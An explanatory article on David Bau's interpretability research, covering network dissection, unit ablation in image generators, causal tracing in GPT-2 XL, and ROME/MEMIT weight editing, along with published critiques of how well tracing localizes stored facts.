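# David Bau's research on locating and editing knowledge in neural networks

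## Background: neural networks and the course of Bau's work

David Bau is a computer scientist at Northeastern University in Boston who studies what happens inside trained neural networks, the programs behind image recognition, image generation and chatbots. Since 2017 he and his collaborators have looked for the parts of a network that hold a particular concept, such as a tree, or a particular fact, such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. They test their findings by changing those parts and observing how the output changes. In some work they also permanently change the network's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that it produces new images or answers. The research belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that explains a network's behavior by its internal computations.

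### Units, weights and training

A neural network is a long calculation that consists of a great many small, similar steps. Each step is the job of one *unit*, or neuron. The unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a *weight* that belongs to that connection, and adds up the results. If the sum is positive, the unit passes it on. If the sum is negative, it passes on zero. For inputs x₁ to xₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ, the output is

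$$\max(0,\; w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n).$$

Suppose a unit has two inputs, with weights 3 and −4. Inputs of 2 and 1 give a weighted sum of 2, which the unit passes on. If the second input rises to 2, the sum falls to −2 and the unit outputs 0. Most networks also add a constant to the sum, and many use a smoother curve instead of a cut-off at zero, but the principle is the same.

Units are arranged in *layers*. The first layer receives the picture or text as numbers, each later layer works on the results of earlier ones, and the last layer gives the answer. The *activation* of a unit or layer is the value it takes while the network processes one input. Activations therefore change with every input, while the weights set during training stay the same. In his doctoral thesis, *Dissection of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Bau writes that activations represent the data passing through the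 network and weights represent the rules for processing it.

In a September 2025 interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, *David Bau on How Artificial Intelligence Works*, Bau explains how a neural network learns its rules through training instead of having a person write them. The network starts with random weights and receives an input. If its output meets the goal, the training program slightly strengthens the connections that led to it; if not, it slightly weakens them. A single adjustment might change a weight by one percent or a tenth of a percent, and training repeats the process up to billions of times. VGG-16, an image classifier that Bau often uses as a test case, has 138 million learned weights and performs 19.6 billion arithmetic operations to classify a picture.

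The people who built VGG-16 chose its layers, its training pictures and its goal, but not what any particular unit should respond to. Programmers write each line of an ordinary program for a reason and can explain it, but nobody wrote the network's weights. In 1950, Alan Turing predicted that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant" of its inner workings, a remark that Bau discusses at the end of the thesis.

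Anyone who has the network can inspect its numbers. In a second interview with Mounk, from June 2026, Bau remarks that a neuroscientist may need five years to examine a handful of neurons in a mouse, whereas a computer scientist can record billions of signals in a few minutes. The difficulty is working out what the signals mean. Some researchers avoid it by building models simple enough for a person to read. Bau works on *post-hoc* interpretability, which means investigating a large network after it has been trained, much as a biologist investigates an organism.

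Researchers disagree about how well neural networks are understood. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons can now be understood, even in models with trillions of weights. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work.

### Three kinds of network

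Bau's early work concerns *convolutional image classifiers*, which assign a photograph to a category from a fixed list. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every position in the picture, so each unit, or channel, outputs a map of numbers that shows where a particular pattern occurs. For instance, unit 208 in a late layer of a VGG-16 network gives high values over the upper bodies of two players in a photograph of a baseball field. Across many photographs, it responds to people wearing hats. The network was trained to name kinds of places, and hats were not among the categories.

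In a *generative adversarial network*, or GAN, a network called the generator turns a list of random numbers into an image of, say, a church or a kitchen. The list has 512 numbers in the models that Bau dissected. During training, a second network learns to tell the generator's images from real photographs, and the generator's weights change to make that harder. The photographs need no labels. For Bau's purposes, a generator has an advantage over a classifier because a researcher can switch off a few units and see what disappears from the image. In a classifier, the only visible result is a change in its choice of category.

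The third kind of network is the *transformer language model*, the type behind ChatGPT. It splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token by assigning a probability to each of perhaps 50,000 candidates. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) use the prompt "The Space Needle is located in the city of", which GPT reliably continues with "Seattle". They look most closely at GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights and is small by present standards.

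For every token, a transformer holds a list of numbers, or vector, which each layer updates. The vector for one token at one layer is a *hidden state*. If h stands for a hidden state, i for the token's position and l for the layer, the update is

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}.$$

The new hidden state is the old one plus two contributions, a and m. The layer's *attention heads* produce a by copying information from earlier tokens to later ones. Its *MLP* (multilayer perceptron), a small network of two weight matrices, produces m by processing each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model computes its prediction from the final token's hidden state.

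In the Space Needle prompt, that final token is "of". The word "of" doesn't favor Seattle, so information about the tower must have reached the token's hidden state from earlier in the sentence through attention, the only part of the model that moves information between tokens. The sentence never mentions Seattle, so the connection between the tower and the city has to come from the weights.

### The course of the work

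Bau came to this research after a long career in software. He studied mathematics at Harvard and computer science at Cornell, where he wrote a textbook on numerical linear algebra with his adviser, Lloyd N. Trefethen. He then worked at Microsoft, Google and other companies. According to his curriculum vitae, his last industry job was with Google Image Search. In 2015 he began a doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) under Antonio Torralba, a computer vision researcher.

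Bau's first MIT paper, written in 2017 with Bolei Zhou, Aditya Khosla, Aude Oliva and Torralba, matched units in image classifiers with visual concepts. By 2019 he was applying the approach to GANs with Jun-Yan Zhu and others, and in 2020 Bau, Steven Liu, Tongzhou Wang, Zhu and Torralba rewrote the weights of image generators to change the images they produce. His 2021 thesis brings these studies together. Bau spent the following year in Martin Wattenberg's laboratory at Harvard and moved to Northeastern in 2022. That year he and Kevin Meng, as equal contributors, published the study of facts in GPT with Alex Andonian and Yonatan Belinkov, which extends the work on locating and editing knowledge to language models.

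Since then the group has increasingly turned from single facts to procedures. Bau's *Publications* lists work led by Eric Todd on how language models represent a task, by Sheridan Feucht on how they copy text, by Arnab Sen Sharma on how they pick items out of a list, and by Nikhil Prakash on how they track the beliefs of characters in a story. The studies of lists and beliefs both appeared in 2026. Meanwhile, Rohit Gandikota has led work on erasing and adjusting concepts in newer image generators. Since 2024 Bau has also directed the National Deep Inference Fabric, a publicly funded service that lets researchers inspect large models. He is usually the last author on the papers from these years, with a student or colleague first, so "Bau's work" means the work of a changing group.

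### What a network knows and what it uses

When *Network Dissection*, his first MIT paper, came out in 2017, Bau presented it as a small part of the larger problem of how people can keep understanding and controlling the systems they build as those systems grow more complex. In the 2025 interview, he recalls that mainstream researchers long preferred methods whose internal numbers they could explain, and that neural networks won out only because they worked so well that the field grew comfortable with not understanding them. He argues that engineers have historically had a duty to understand what they make, and that it is a "fundamental error" to teach a new generation of computer scientists that looking inside is not their responsibility.

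A neural network can pass the standard test, which measures how well it does on data kept out of training, and still have learned an unreliable rule. In an example Bau gives Mounk, a classifier that must separate cats from dogs may rely only on the tips of the ears, since cats' ears are pointed and most dogs' are not. If the test pictures come from the same collection as the training pictures, the classifier can pass even though it will call a pointy-eared dog a cat.

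Bau thinks a chatbot's explanations of its own behavior, including the "thinking" text that many models display, are worth reading but are incomplete evidence. In the June 2026 interview, he gives the example of a woman who asks a model whether it refused her a loan because of her gender. The model replies that it does not know her gender. Developers train models not to express gender bias, so the model would probably give that reply whether or not it was true.

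To check the reply, a researcher has to look inside the network, and Bau reduces this to two questions: "what does it know, and what does it use?" A network *knows* something, in this sense, if the information is somewhere in its activations. Yida Chen, working with Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas, looked for such information by *probing*, which means training a second, smaller network, the probe, to read it from the activations. Their probe had to predict a user's gender, age, education and income from a language model's activations alone, and its predictions were fairly accurate. This counts as evidence of what the language model knows only if the probe is simple. A large, powerful probe might infer the user's gender from scattered clues, and its success would then reveal little about the language model.

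Even a very simple probe can't show whether the model uses the applicant's sex in its loan decision, because, as Bau told Mounk, the information may be "just hanging around". Testing that requires *patching*, his general term for methods that change something inside the network and measure the effect. In the loan case, one would keep the application the same, switch the model's internal representation of the applicant from female to male, and see whether the decision changed. A bank could not run this experiment on a human loan officer. The experiment depends on having found the right representation, since a careless change might also disturb other information about the applicant.

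When a probe gives a striking result, it is easy to overlook the difference between a model containing information and using it. Bau describes asking a language model to translate the Spanish word *gato* (cat) into Portuguese, where the word is also *gato*. A technique known as the logit lens takes the part of the model that turns its final hidden state into words and applies it to hidden states from earlier layers. About halfway through the network, the readout gives English words such as "cat" and "feline", and sometimes the Chinese word, rather than Spanish or Portuguese. Bau takes this as a sign that the model forms a representation of the concept that doesn't belong to any one language. The readout makes that plausible, but by itself it shows only that the concept is present at that layer. Patching can test whether the translation depends on it.

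### Three senses of "where"

Both questions lead to what Bau calls localization, the question of whether a concept or fact is located in a small part of the network or spread throughout it. That part need not be a single unit. Bau says most researchers now look for directions, which are weighted combinations of many units' activations. One additional layer could turn any such combination into a single unit, so the difference between directions and units is smaller than it sounds. The word "where" causes more confusion, because it can mean three different things even for a simple fact like the location of the Space Needle.

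A part of the network may *respond to* the fact. Suppose some unit in a language model is highly active whenever a text concerns something in Seattle, including the Space Needle prompt. A researcher who has recorded its activations on many texts can say that information about Seattle is available at that unit, but the model might give the same answer without the unit.

A part of the network may *carry* the fact to the output. Researchers test this with a causal intervention, in which they change an activation and see whether the answer changes. Meng and colleagues disrupt the words "Space Needle" at the input, so that the model can no longer identify the subject, and then restore one hidden state at a time to see which ones bring "Seattle" back. Those hidden states affect the answer, but they exist only while the model is processing that prompt, and the information they carry need not come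 from the model's long-term knowledge. If an earlier sentence in the prompt had mentioned that the tower is in Seattle, attention heads could copy the city's name forward even if the model had never learned the fact.

Finally, a set of weights may *store* the fact. GPT can complete the sentence again when nothing remains of the first prompt, so its weights must hold what it learned about the Space Needle. The strong claim is that a small, identifiable set of weights is responsible. Meng and colleagues test this claim through *model editing*, in which they change one weight matrix in one MLP layer so that the model places the Space Needle in Paris. To count as a change of fact, the edit should also produce the new answer when the question is reworded, and it should leave the model's answers about other landmarks unchanged.

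It is easy to confuse neurons with weights when describing an edit. Mounk, recalling a similar experiment that made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, describes changing a couple of neurons, while the lab's summary, in Bau's *Knowing What Neural Networks Know*, describes changing a small set of weights. The distinction matters because a successful edit proves only that the altered weights can determine the answer, not that training stored the original fact there. A new association in one layer might override an old one that is still intact in another.

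## Where a concept or fact is represented: matching and causal tests

Network Dissection, the method Bau published in 2017, tests whether a unit responds to a concept, which is the weakest claim about where the concept is represented. Researchers had often decided this by looking at the pictures that activated a unit most strongly and judging what they had in common. Bau and his co-authors instead had a computer score every unit, which let them compare whole layers and networks.

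### Matching units with concepts

The method needs images in which people have labeled what appears and where. Bau's team merged several existing collections into one, called Broden, whose labels cover scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colors. Most labels apply to individual pixels, so a black pixel on a cat's front leg has the labels "cat", "leg" and "black". The team scored each unit against 1,197 concepts.

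To score a unit, they run every picture through the network and record the unit's activation at each position. They then find the value that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the whole collection. The unit's map is coarser than the picture, so they enlarge it to the picture's size and mark every pixel above that value. The marked area, or mask, shows where the unit is unusually active. Its agreement with the labeled area for a concept is the *intersection over union*, or IoU:

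$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

M is the mask of unit k in picture x, and L is the set of pixels labeled c. The score is the number of pixels in both M and L divided by the number in at least one of them, so it is 1 if the two areas always coincide and 0 if they never overlap. A unit counts as a detector for a concept if its score is above 0.04. If its score exceeds 0.04 for several concepts, it is labeled with the highest-scoring one.

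A cut-off of 0.04 is low, since two areas of the same size reach it when they share only about 8% of their pixels. It is low partly because the mask has a small, fixed size, so even a unit that tracked the sky perfectly would have a mask covering only a little of the sky. Bau's team reports that other cut-offs change how many units count as detectors but not how the networks rank, so the counts are better for comparing networks than for measuring how much of one network a person could understand.

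The team also asked raters to check the labels for units in AlexNet, an early image classifier. Among the units that people could interpret in its last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of labels written by people. The gap was wider in the first layer, at 37% compared with 82%, because Broden has too few labels for the simple patterns that units respond to there.

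### What the rotation experiment shows

Earlier researchers had reported that any random combination of units matches some concept as well as a single unit does, so a unit that matches "lamp" might not be special. Bau's team tested this on the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet that classifies places. They applied a random rotation to the layer's 256 units, which produced 256 new ones, each a weighted combination of all the old ones.

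With only two units, whose activations are a and b, a rotation by 45 degrees gives

$$\frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2}} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{b-a}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

If unit a responds to lamps and unit b responds to grass, each new unit depends on both. No information is lost, since adding and subtracting the new values recovers the old ones.

The random rotation removed 80% of the distinct concepts that the layer's units had matched, and partial rotations removed fewer. The network's accuracy stayed exactly the same by construction, because later layers can undo the rotation before they do anything else. Two networks can therefore perform identically even though one has many more units that a person can name.

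Training had therefore made individual units match concepts much more often than chance would. But the comparison was only with random mixtures of units, and a carefully chosen combination might match a concept better than any single unit. The experiment also doesn't show that each unit responds to only one thing, because the method keeps only the best label for each unit. For example, a unit that responded to lamps and, less often, to grass would count as a lamp detector.

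A fixed list of concepts also leaves some units without a name. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) asked people to describe the 512 units in one layer of a network that generates living rooms. People gave consistent descriptions of 201 units, and the automatic method confidently labeled 154 of those. One of the remaining units was reliably active on the white bars at the top and bottom of letterboxed pictures, but the method had no label for such bars. People also made mistakes. They called one unit a sofa unit after seeing the 20 pictures that activated it most strongly, but across 1,000 pictures it was active mostly on ceilings.

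### The dispute over single neurons

By 2023, many researchers had stopped treating the neuron as the right unit to study. Anthropic (2023) argued that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding because many are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to seemingly unrelated inputs. Its standard example was a neuron in an image classifier that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over several neurons, so each neuron helps represent several unrelated ones. Researchers began training a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to separate the mixed concepts into a larger set of features.

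The rotation experiment is compatible with this view, since a unit can match a concept much better than a random mixture of units does and still respond to other things. But several studies in 2026 argue that researchers gave up on neurons too early. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as those of sparse autoencoders, so explaining a model's behavior with neurons need not involve more parts than explaining it with autoencoder features.

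Cammarata, who helped find an early example of superposition, now thinks researchers misread it. A car feature in an image classifier seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later, but Cammarata says no later neuron reads the combination back out. Preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B suggest that, counting positive and negative activations separately, about 90% of neurons have one main function and about 7% have two related ones. Some apparent mixtures are extensions of one idea. For example, a neuron that responded to "iy" came to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself". Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on the weakest activation counted and on the definition of a single function.

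In the companion paper *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested whether written descriptions of neurons predict when those neurons are active. Given a description, a second model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The team also set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the studied model's specialized MLP blocks to zero, which raised that model's prediction error by only 2.9%. They accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

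*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply on the forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), repeated the second test on 23 open models with the same allowance for error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model needs for each token falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest has so many more neurons that it still needs about twenty times as many per token. An explanation of one prediction may therefore be very long even if each neuron is readable.

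Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output, not only at what activates it. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, although those inputs have little in common and an automatic description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John. Bau's group had made a similar shift in 2018, from studying what a unit responds to toward studying what it does.

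### Why a match is not a cause

Bau and colleagues moved from matching to causal tests when they studied image generators. A generator's later layers compute the picture only from the activations of an earlier layer, so that layer must contain all the information about any tree in the picture. The researchers therefore asked whether a small set of units in that layer controls the trees. They first matched units with concepts as before, except that a separate image-recognition network marked the trees in each generated picture.

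A unit that is active wherever trees appear may not produce them. It might respond to trees that other units are producing, or it might control something that usually accompanies trees, such as shade. Several units may also do the same job. In one layer of a network that generates pictures of dining rooms, 31 of the 512 units match tables or parts of tables. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) describes a unit in a kitchen generator whose activation predicts with 78.2% accuracy whether a picture will contain a large window. The generator can still draw large windows when that unit is inactive.

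To find out what units cause, the researchers change them. *Ablation* sets the activations of a chosen group of units to zero while the rest of the layer keeps its values. *Insertion* sets them to a high value, namely their average activation at places where the object normally appears. If the group controls trees, ablation should remove trees and insertion should add them. The *average causal effect* of a set of units U on a concept c combines the two:

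$$\delta_{U\to c} = \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_i)] - \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_a)]$$

Here xᵢ is the picture after insertion, xₐ is the picture after ablation, and s marks where the concept appears. E is the average over many pictures and positions. If trees cover 30% of the tested positions when the units are on and 10% when they are off, the difference is 0.2. Bau and colleagues then divide this difference by how common trees are in unaltered pictures, so they can compare rare objects with common ones.

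There are too many possible groups of 20 units among 512 to test them all, so the researchers give each unit a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly to intervene on it. They adjust all the numbers together to increase the causal effect, and penalize large values to keep the group small. They then keep the 20 units with the highest numbers.

In a generator of outdoor church scenes, one unit in the fourth layer is active over trees of many shapes and colors. Turning off more of the tree units removes more trees but leaves the buildings. In the 2020 paper, Bau and colleagues turned off the 20 units that best matched trees, and the number of tree pixels across 10,000 pictures fell by 53.3%. Where a tree had hidden part of a church, the generator drew plausible walls and windows. The best-matching units therefore cause the generator to draw trees, but other units must contribute to the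 trees that remain.

Insertion makes trees appear in new places, in forms that suit the surroundings, though the evidence for this is mainly example pictures. Bau and colleagues measured door insertion in more detail. Activating the same 20 door units adds a door fairly easily on a building, especially where there is already a window, but almost never on a tree or in the sky. When they traced the change through the generator, they found that it affected the final layers less near trees and sky than near buildings. A unit's effect therefore depends on what the rest of the network is doing, and a "door unit" adds doors only where later layers preserve the change.

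Turning off 20 units can remove most people or curtains from conference rooms, but it only makes tables and chairs smaller or sparser. The effects also depend on which units are turned off. When the researchers turned off 20 units they had linked to visible flaws, people preferred the new pictures 72.4% of the time, compared with 49.9% for 20 random units.

In the 2020 paper, Bau and his colleagues also removed units from a VGG-16 classifier of places. When they removed the four units most important for recognizing ski resorts, which respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees, the classifier's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other places fell from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing the 20 most important units lowered it to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, but barely changed accuracy over all 365 kinds of place.

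### Causal tracing in a language model

Meng and colleagues asked which hidden states in a language model carry the information that leads to a correct answer, such as one about the Space Needle. Such an answer has no pixels to match with a unit and no obvious group of units to turn off, so they adapted *causal mediation analysis*, a statistical method that measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate step. In their version, *causal tracing*, the cause is the subject's name, the effect is the probability of the correct answer, and each hidden state is a possible intermediate step.

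The researchers run the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save every hidden state. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the input vectors for "Space Needle", which obscures the subject and makes "Seattle" a less likely output. In the third run, they add the same noise but restore the saved hidden state at one token and one layer, then measure how much the probability of "Seattle" recovers. They repeat the third run for every token and layer.

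Let o be the correct answer, P its probability in the clean run, and P with an asterisk its probability in the corrupted run. The *total effect* of the noise and the *indirect effect* of a hidden state h are

$$\mathrm{TE} = P[o] - P_*[o], \qquad \mathrm{IE} = P_{*,\,\text{clean } h}[o] - P_*[o].$$

For example, if the noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 80% to 5%, and restoring one hidden state raised it to 45%, the total effect would be 75 percentage points and that state's indirect effect would be 40 points.

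The researchers averaged these effects over 1,000 factual statements that GPT-2 XL could already complete correctly. The noise cut the probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to about 8.5%, a total effect of 18.6 points. Restoring a single hidden state at layer 15, on the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points on average, nearly half of what the noise had removed. This effect was a new finding. States near the end of the model on the prompt's last token also had large effects, as expected, since the model computes its answer from them.

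The researchers restored the contributions of the MLPs and the attention heads separately to see which was responsible. At the subject's last token, restoring the MLPs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention recovered 1.6. They restored about ten neighboring layers at once because restoring one at a time did almost nothing. At the prompt's last token, attention mattered more than the MLPs.

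In a further test, the researchers restored a clean hidden state in a low layer but held the MLP outputs above it, on the same token, at their corrupted values. The restored state lost most of its effect. States in higher layers kept theirs, and holding the attention outputs fixed instead caused no such drop. This suggests that the low-layer states matter because the middle MLPs process them.

From these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle MLP layers recall facts at the last token of the subject's name. On this account, the MLPs take in a vector that identifies the Space Needle and add what the model has learned about it, including its city. Attention in higher layers then copies that information to the end of the prompt. The researchers also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well. They then edited the weights of those layers, using a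 method called ROME, to test whether the weights hold the facts.

Some individual cases also differ from the average. When the model predicts the maker of Windows Media Player, the decisive token is "Windows", the first word of the subject rather than the last. In the larger models GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, the traces look similar overall, but attention in the first layers matters more at the subject's last token. The researchers acknowledge that this attention may help store facts.

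### Does the result depend on the noise?

Causal tracing corrupts the prompt, and the method of corruption could affect the results. Meng and colleagues tried noise with a different distribution and also corrupted the token after the subject. The pattern stayed much the same as long as the noise was strong enough to damage the answer. But each of these checks still gives the model noisy vectors unlike anything it processed in training.

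Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of facts, either adding noise to the subject or replacing it with another real one, such as the Colosseum in place of the Eiffel Tower. Restoring the MLPs on the subject's last token produced a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but a much weaker one with a replaced name. Across their tests, noise produced peaks two to five times as high as replacement did.

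They suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal processing as well as removing information. In a simpler task, a smaller GPT-2 must complete a sentence with the correct name out of two. On a normal prompt, the attention heads that copy the name give it an average weight of 0.58. With noise, these heads split their attention almost evenly between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21, whereas replacing a name leaves their usual pattern intact. Restoring the signals that normally guide the heads repairs the answer fully after a replacement but only about halfway after noise.

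Restoring a window of neighboring MLP layers together also sharpens the peak. In the noise experiments, the peak was 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the effects of restoring each layer alone. Zhang and Nanda therefore read such a peak as the joint effect of the window. It doesn't show that a layer at its center would have much effect alone.

They do not call the original results illusory, and on some arithmetic tasks replacement gives a sharper peak than noise. The two tests also measure somewhat different things. Noise hides nearly everything about the Eiffel Tower, while replacing it with the Colosseum preserves the information that the subject is a famous European landmark, so a restored state has to supply only what distinguishes the two landmarks.

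Replacement supports the claim about the subject's last token more strongly than noise does. Measured by probability, the MLPs at that token had 4.33 times the total effect of those at the middle tokens of the name with replacement, and 1.74 times with noise. Zhang and Nanda prefer to measure the gap between the model's raw scores for the right and wrong answers. By that measure, the ratio was 1.22 with replacement and 0.77 with noise, so the middle tokens mattered more under noise. The evidence that the last token is special is therefore fairly good when the input contains a real name, but the evidence for a narrow band of middle layers is weaker than the original traces suggested.

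## Rewriting the weights that store an association

Causal tracing measures hidden states, so Bau's group tests claims about storage by editing weights. The method treats a weight matrix as a memory, an idea from the early 1970s that Bau first used to edit an image generator.

### A matrix as a memory

An *associative memory* stores pairs of vectors, each consisting of a *key* that identifies something and a *value* that holds what goes with it. The memory is a matrix W, and multiplying it by a key k gives the value, v = Wk. Retrieval is exact if all the keys have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, but the matrix can then hold only as many pairs as there are numbers in a key. With more pairs than that, the keys can't all be at right angles, and the best matrix is the one that minimizes the total squared error over all pairs.

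In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) treat a convolutional layer of a generator as a memory that stores associations between keys and values. In their example, a key is the list of 512 numbers that the layer receives at one location, and its value is the small pattern of features that the layer produces there. The same key tends to match similar places in many pictures. To put hats on horses, a user copies a hat from a rider in one generated picture, pastes it onto a horse's head in another, and marks a few more horses' heads to show where the change should apply. In about eight seconds, the program changes the layer's weights so that the key for a horse's head retrieves the value for a hat, and horses in newly generated pictures wear hats too.

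Other edits removed watermarks or made trees grow out of church towers. *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (2021) extended the method to image classifiers, for example to make a network treat wooden wheels like ordinary wheels.

### How ROME changes a fact

Meng and colleagues used ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) to make a language model place the Space Needle in Paris. ROME treats the second weight matrix of one MLP layer as a memory that maps keys to values. Each key identifies a subject, and its value holds what the model has learned about that subject.

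To find the key, the researchers run the model on 50 short random passages, each followed by "Space Needle". They record the matrix's input at the last token of the name in each run and average these inputs to get k\*.

Next they search for a value v\* that makes the model give the new answer. Without changing any weights yet, they temporarily replace the MLP's output at that token with a trial vector and adjust the vector until the model predicts "Paris". They also penalize any change in how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats the Space Needle as a tower.

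Finally, they insert the pair:

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\mathsf T}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\mathsf T}k_*}$$

W is the original matrix and Ŵ the edited one. Λ is the difference between the desired value v\* and the value W gives for k\*, scaled so that Ŵk\* equals v\* exactly. C summarizes the keys already in use and equals KKᵀ, where K is the matrix whose columns are those keys. Nobody has a list of the model's real keys, so the researchers estimate C from Wikipedia text. The symbol ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. A column times a row gives a "rank one" matrix, meaning that every row is a multiple of the same row.

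A case with two landmarks can be worked by hand. Let the key for the Space Needle be (1, 0) and the key for the Eiffel Tower (0, 1). Let Seattle be the value (1, 0) and Paris the value (0, 1). The identity matrix then gives the right city for each. If C is also the identity, Λ is Paris minus Seattle, or (−1, 1), and the edit is

$$\hat W = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

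The Space Needle's key now gives (0, 1), which is Paris, and the Eiffel Tower's key still gives (0, 1). But suppose a third landmark has the key (0.6, 0.8), which overlaps with both. The edit also changes that landmark's value from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1.4), an unintended side effect. It receives 60% of the edit because its key overlaps with the Space Needle's by 0.6.

C⁻¹ limits this spillover. C is the identity only if the two original keys are the only ones stored. If the third key is stored too, C⁻¹k\* becomes (0.82, −0.24) instead of (1, 0). The third landmark then receives only 37% of the edit, but the Eiffel Tower's value moves by 29% of the edit in the opposite direction. The sum of the squares of these two shares falls from 0.36 to 0.22, the lowest possible for these keys. C⁻¹ steers an edit away from directions that other keys use heavily, but it can't remove the spillover when the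 keys are crowded. Keys in a language model have thousands of numbers, which leaves more room for them to point in different directions.

### The CounterFact test

To test ROME, Meng and colleagues compiled CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements that start out with low probability. After inserting one, they checked whether the new answer had become more probable than the true one on rephrased prompts. They also checked whether the true answer was still more probable on prompts about neighboring subjects, such as other landmarks in Seattle.

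On GPT-2 XL in 2022, ROME succeeded on 96.4% of rephrased prompts and 75.4% of neighboring prompts, which are about subjects that were not edited. The unedited model scored 78.1% on the neighboring prompts, so the edits did little harm there. Plain fine-tuning, which continues ordinary training on the new statement, scored 87.9% on rephrased prompts and 40.4% on neighboring ones. The fine-tuned model often gave the new answer for the unedited subjects too.

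The generated text also changed fairly coherently. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine, although the edit had supplied only the word "medicine". The model still placed the physicist Robert Millikan in astronomy.

ROME edits one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduced MEMIT, which solves for many new pairs together and spreads the change over several MLP layers. After 10,000 CounterFact edits to the larger model GPT-J, MEMIT had a combined score of 85.8, compared with 50.3 for ROME applied repeatedly.

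### From tracing to storage

Successful edits seem to confirm what causal tracing suggested, that the middle MLP layers store facts. The argument has four premises:

1. Restoring the middle MLP outputs at the subject's last token brings back the right answer, so these layers help carry the fact to the output.
2. The input to these layers identifies the subject but does not yet contain the fact, so the fact must come from their weights.
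3. If these weights store the fact, editing them should change the answer, and editing weights elsewhere should work less well.
4. Editing these weights with ROME does change the answer, even when the prompt is reworded.

Tracing does not directly support the claim that the input lacks the fact, because earlier layers may already have added part of it. An edit may also merely override the answer, so the comparison with edits to other weights matters most. Meng and colleagues made this comparison by applying ROME at different layers and tokens of GPT-2 XL. The edits carried over best to rephrased prompts when made at the subject's last token in the middle layers, with a peak at layer 18. But these results are averages over many facts, and the middle layers might simply be easier to edit, wherever a given fact is stored.

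If tracing finds where a fact is stored, an edit should work better where the tracing effect is larger. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* with 652 facts that GPT-J already completed correctly. For each fact and each of nine layers, they measured how much of the right answer's probability returned when they restored the MLP outputs around that layer. Then they used ROME at the same layer to insert a false answer.

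Larger tracing effects did not predict more successful edits. At layer 6, where ROME usually edits GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and in most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

One reason for caution is that ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, leaving little variation for tracing to predict. However, Hase and colleagues found much the same with other editing methods and with scores for rephrased prompts and neighboring subjects. They also tried four other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Tracing results matched editing success most closely when they trained the model to give the right answer despite noise on the subject's name, which is nearly the situation causal tracing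 creates. Even then, tracing explained only about 3% more of the variation than the choice of layer did.

Hase and colleagues, who discussed the methods and conclusions with Meng and Bau, still credit causal tracing with revealing the importance of the subject's last token, where ROME works better on average. In their view, tracing shows where a model carries information during processing, while editing shows where a change can override that information. They suggest that many layers could store a fact and that some happen to do so.

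This is close to Meng and colleagues' original conjecture that the middle layers are interchangeable. If they are, edits should succeed at many layers, and Hase and colleagues' result is less surprising. But then a successful edit at one layer doesn't show where training stored the fact, which is what the edit was meant to show.

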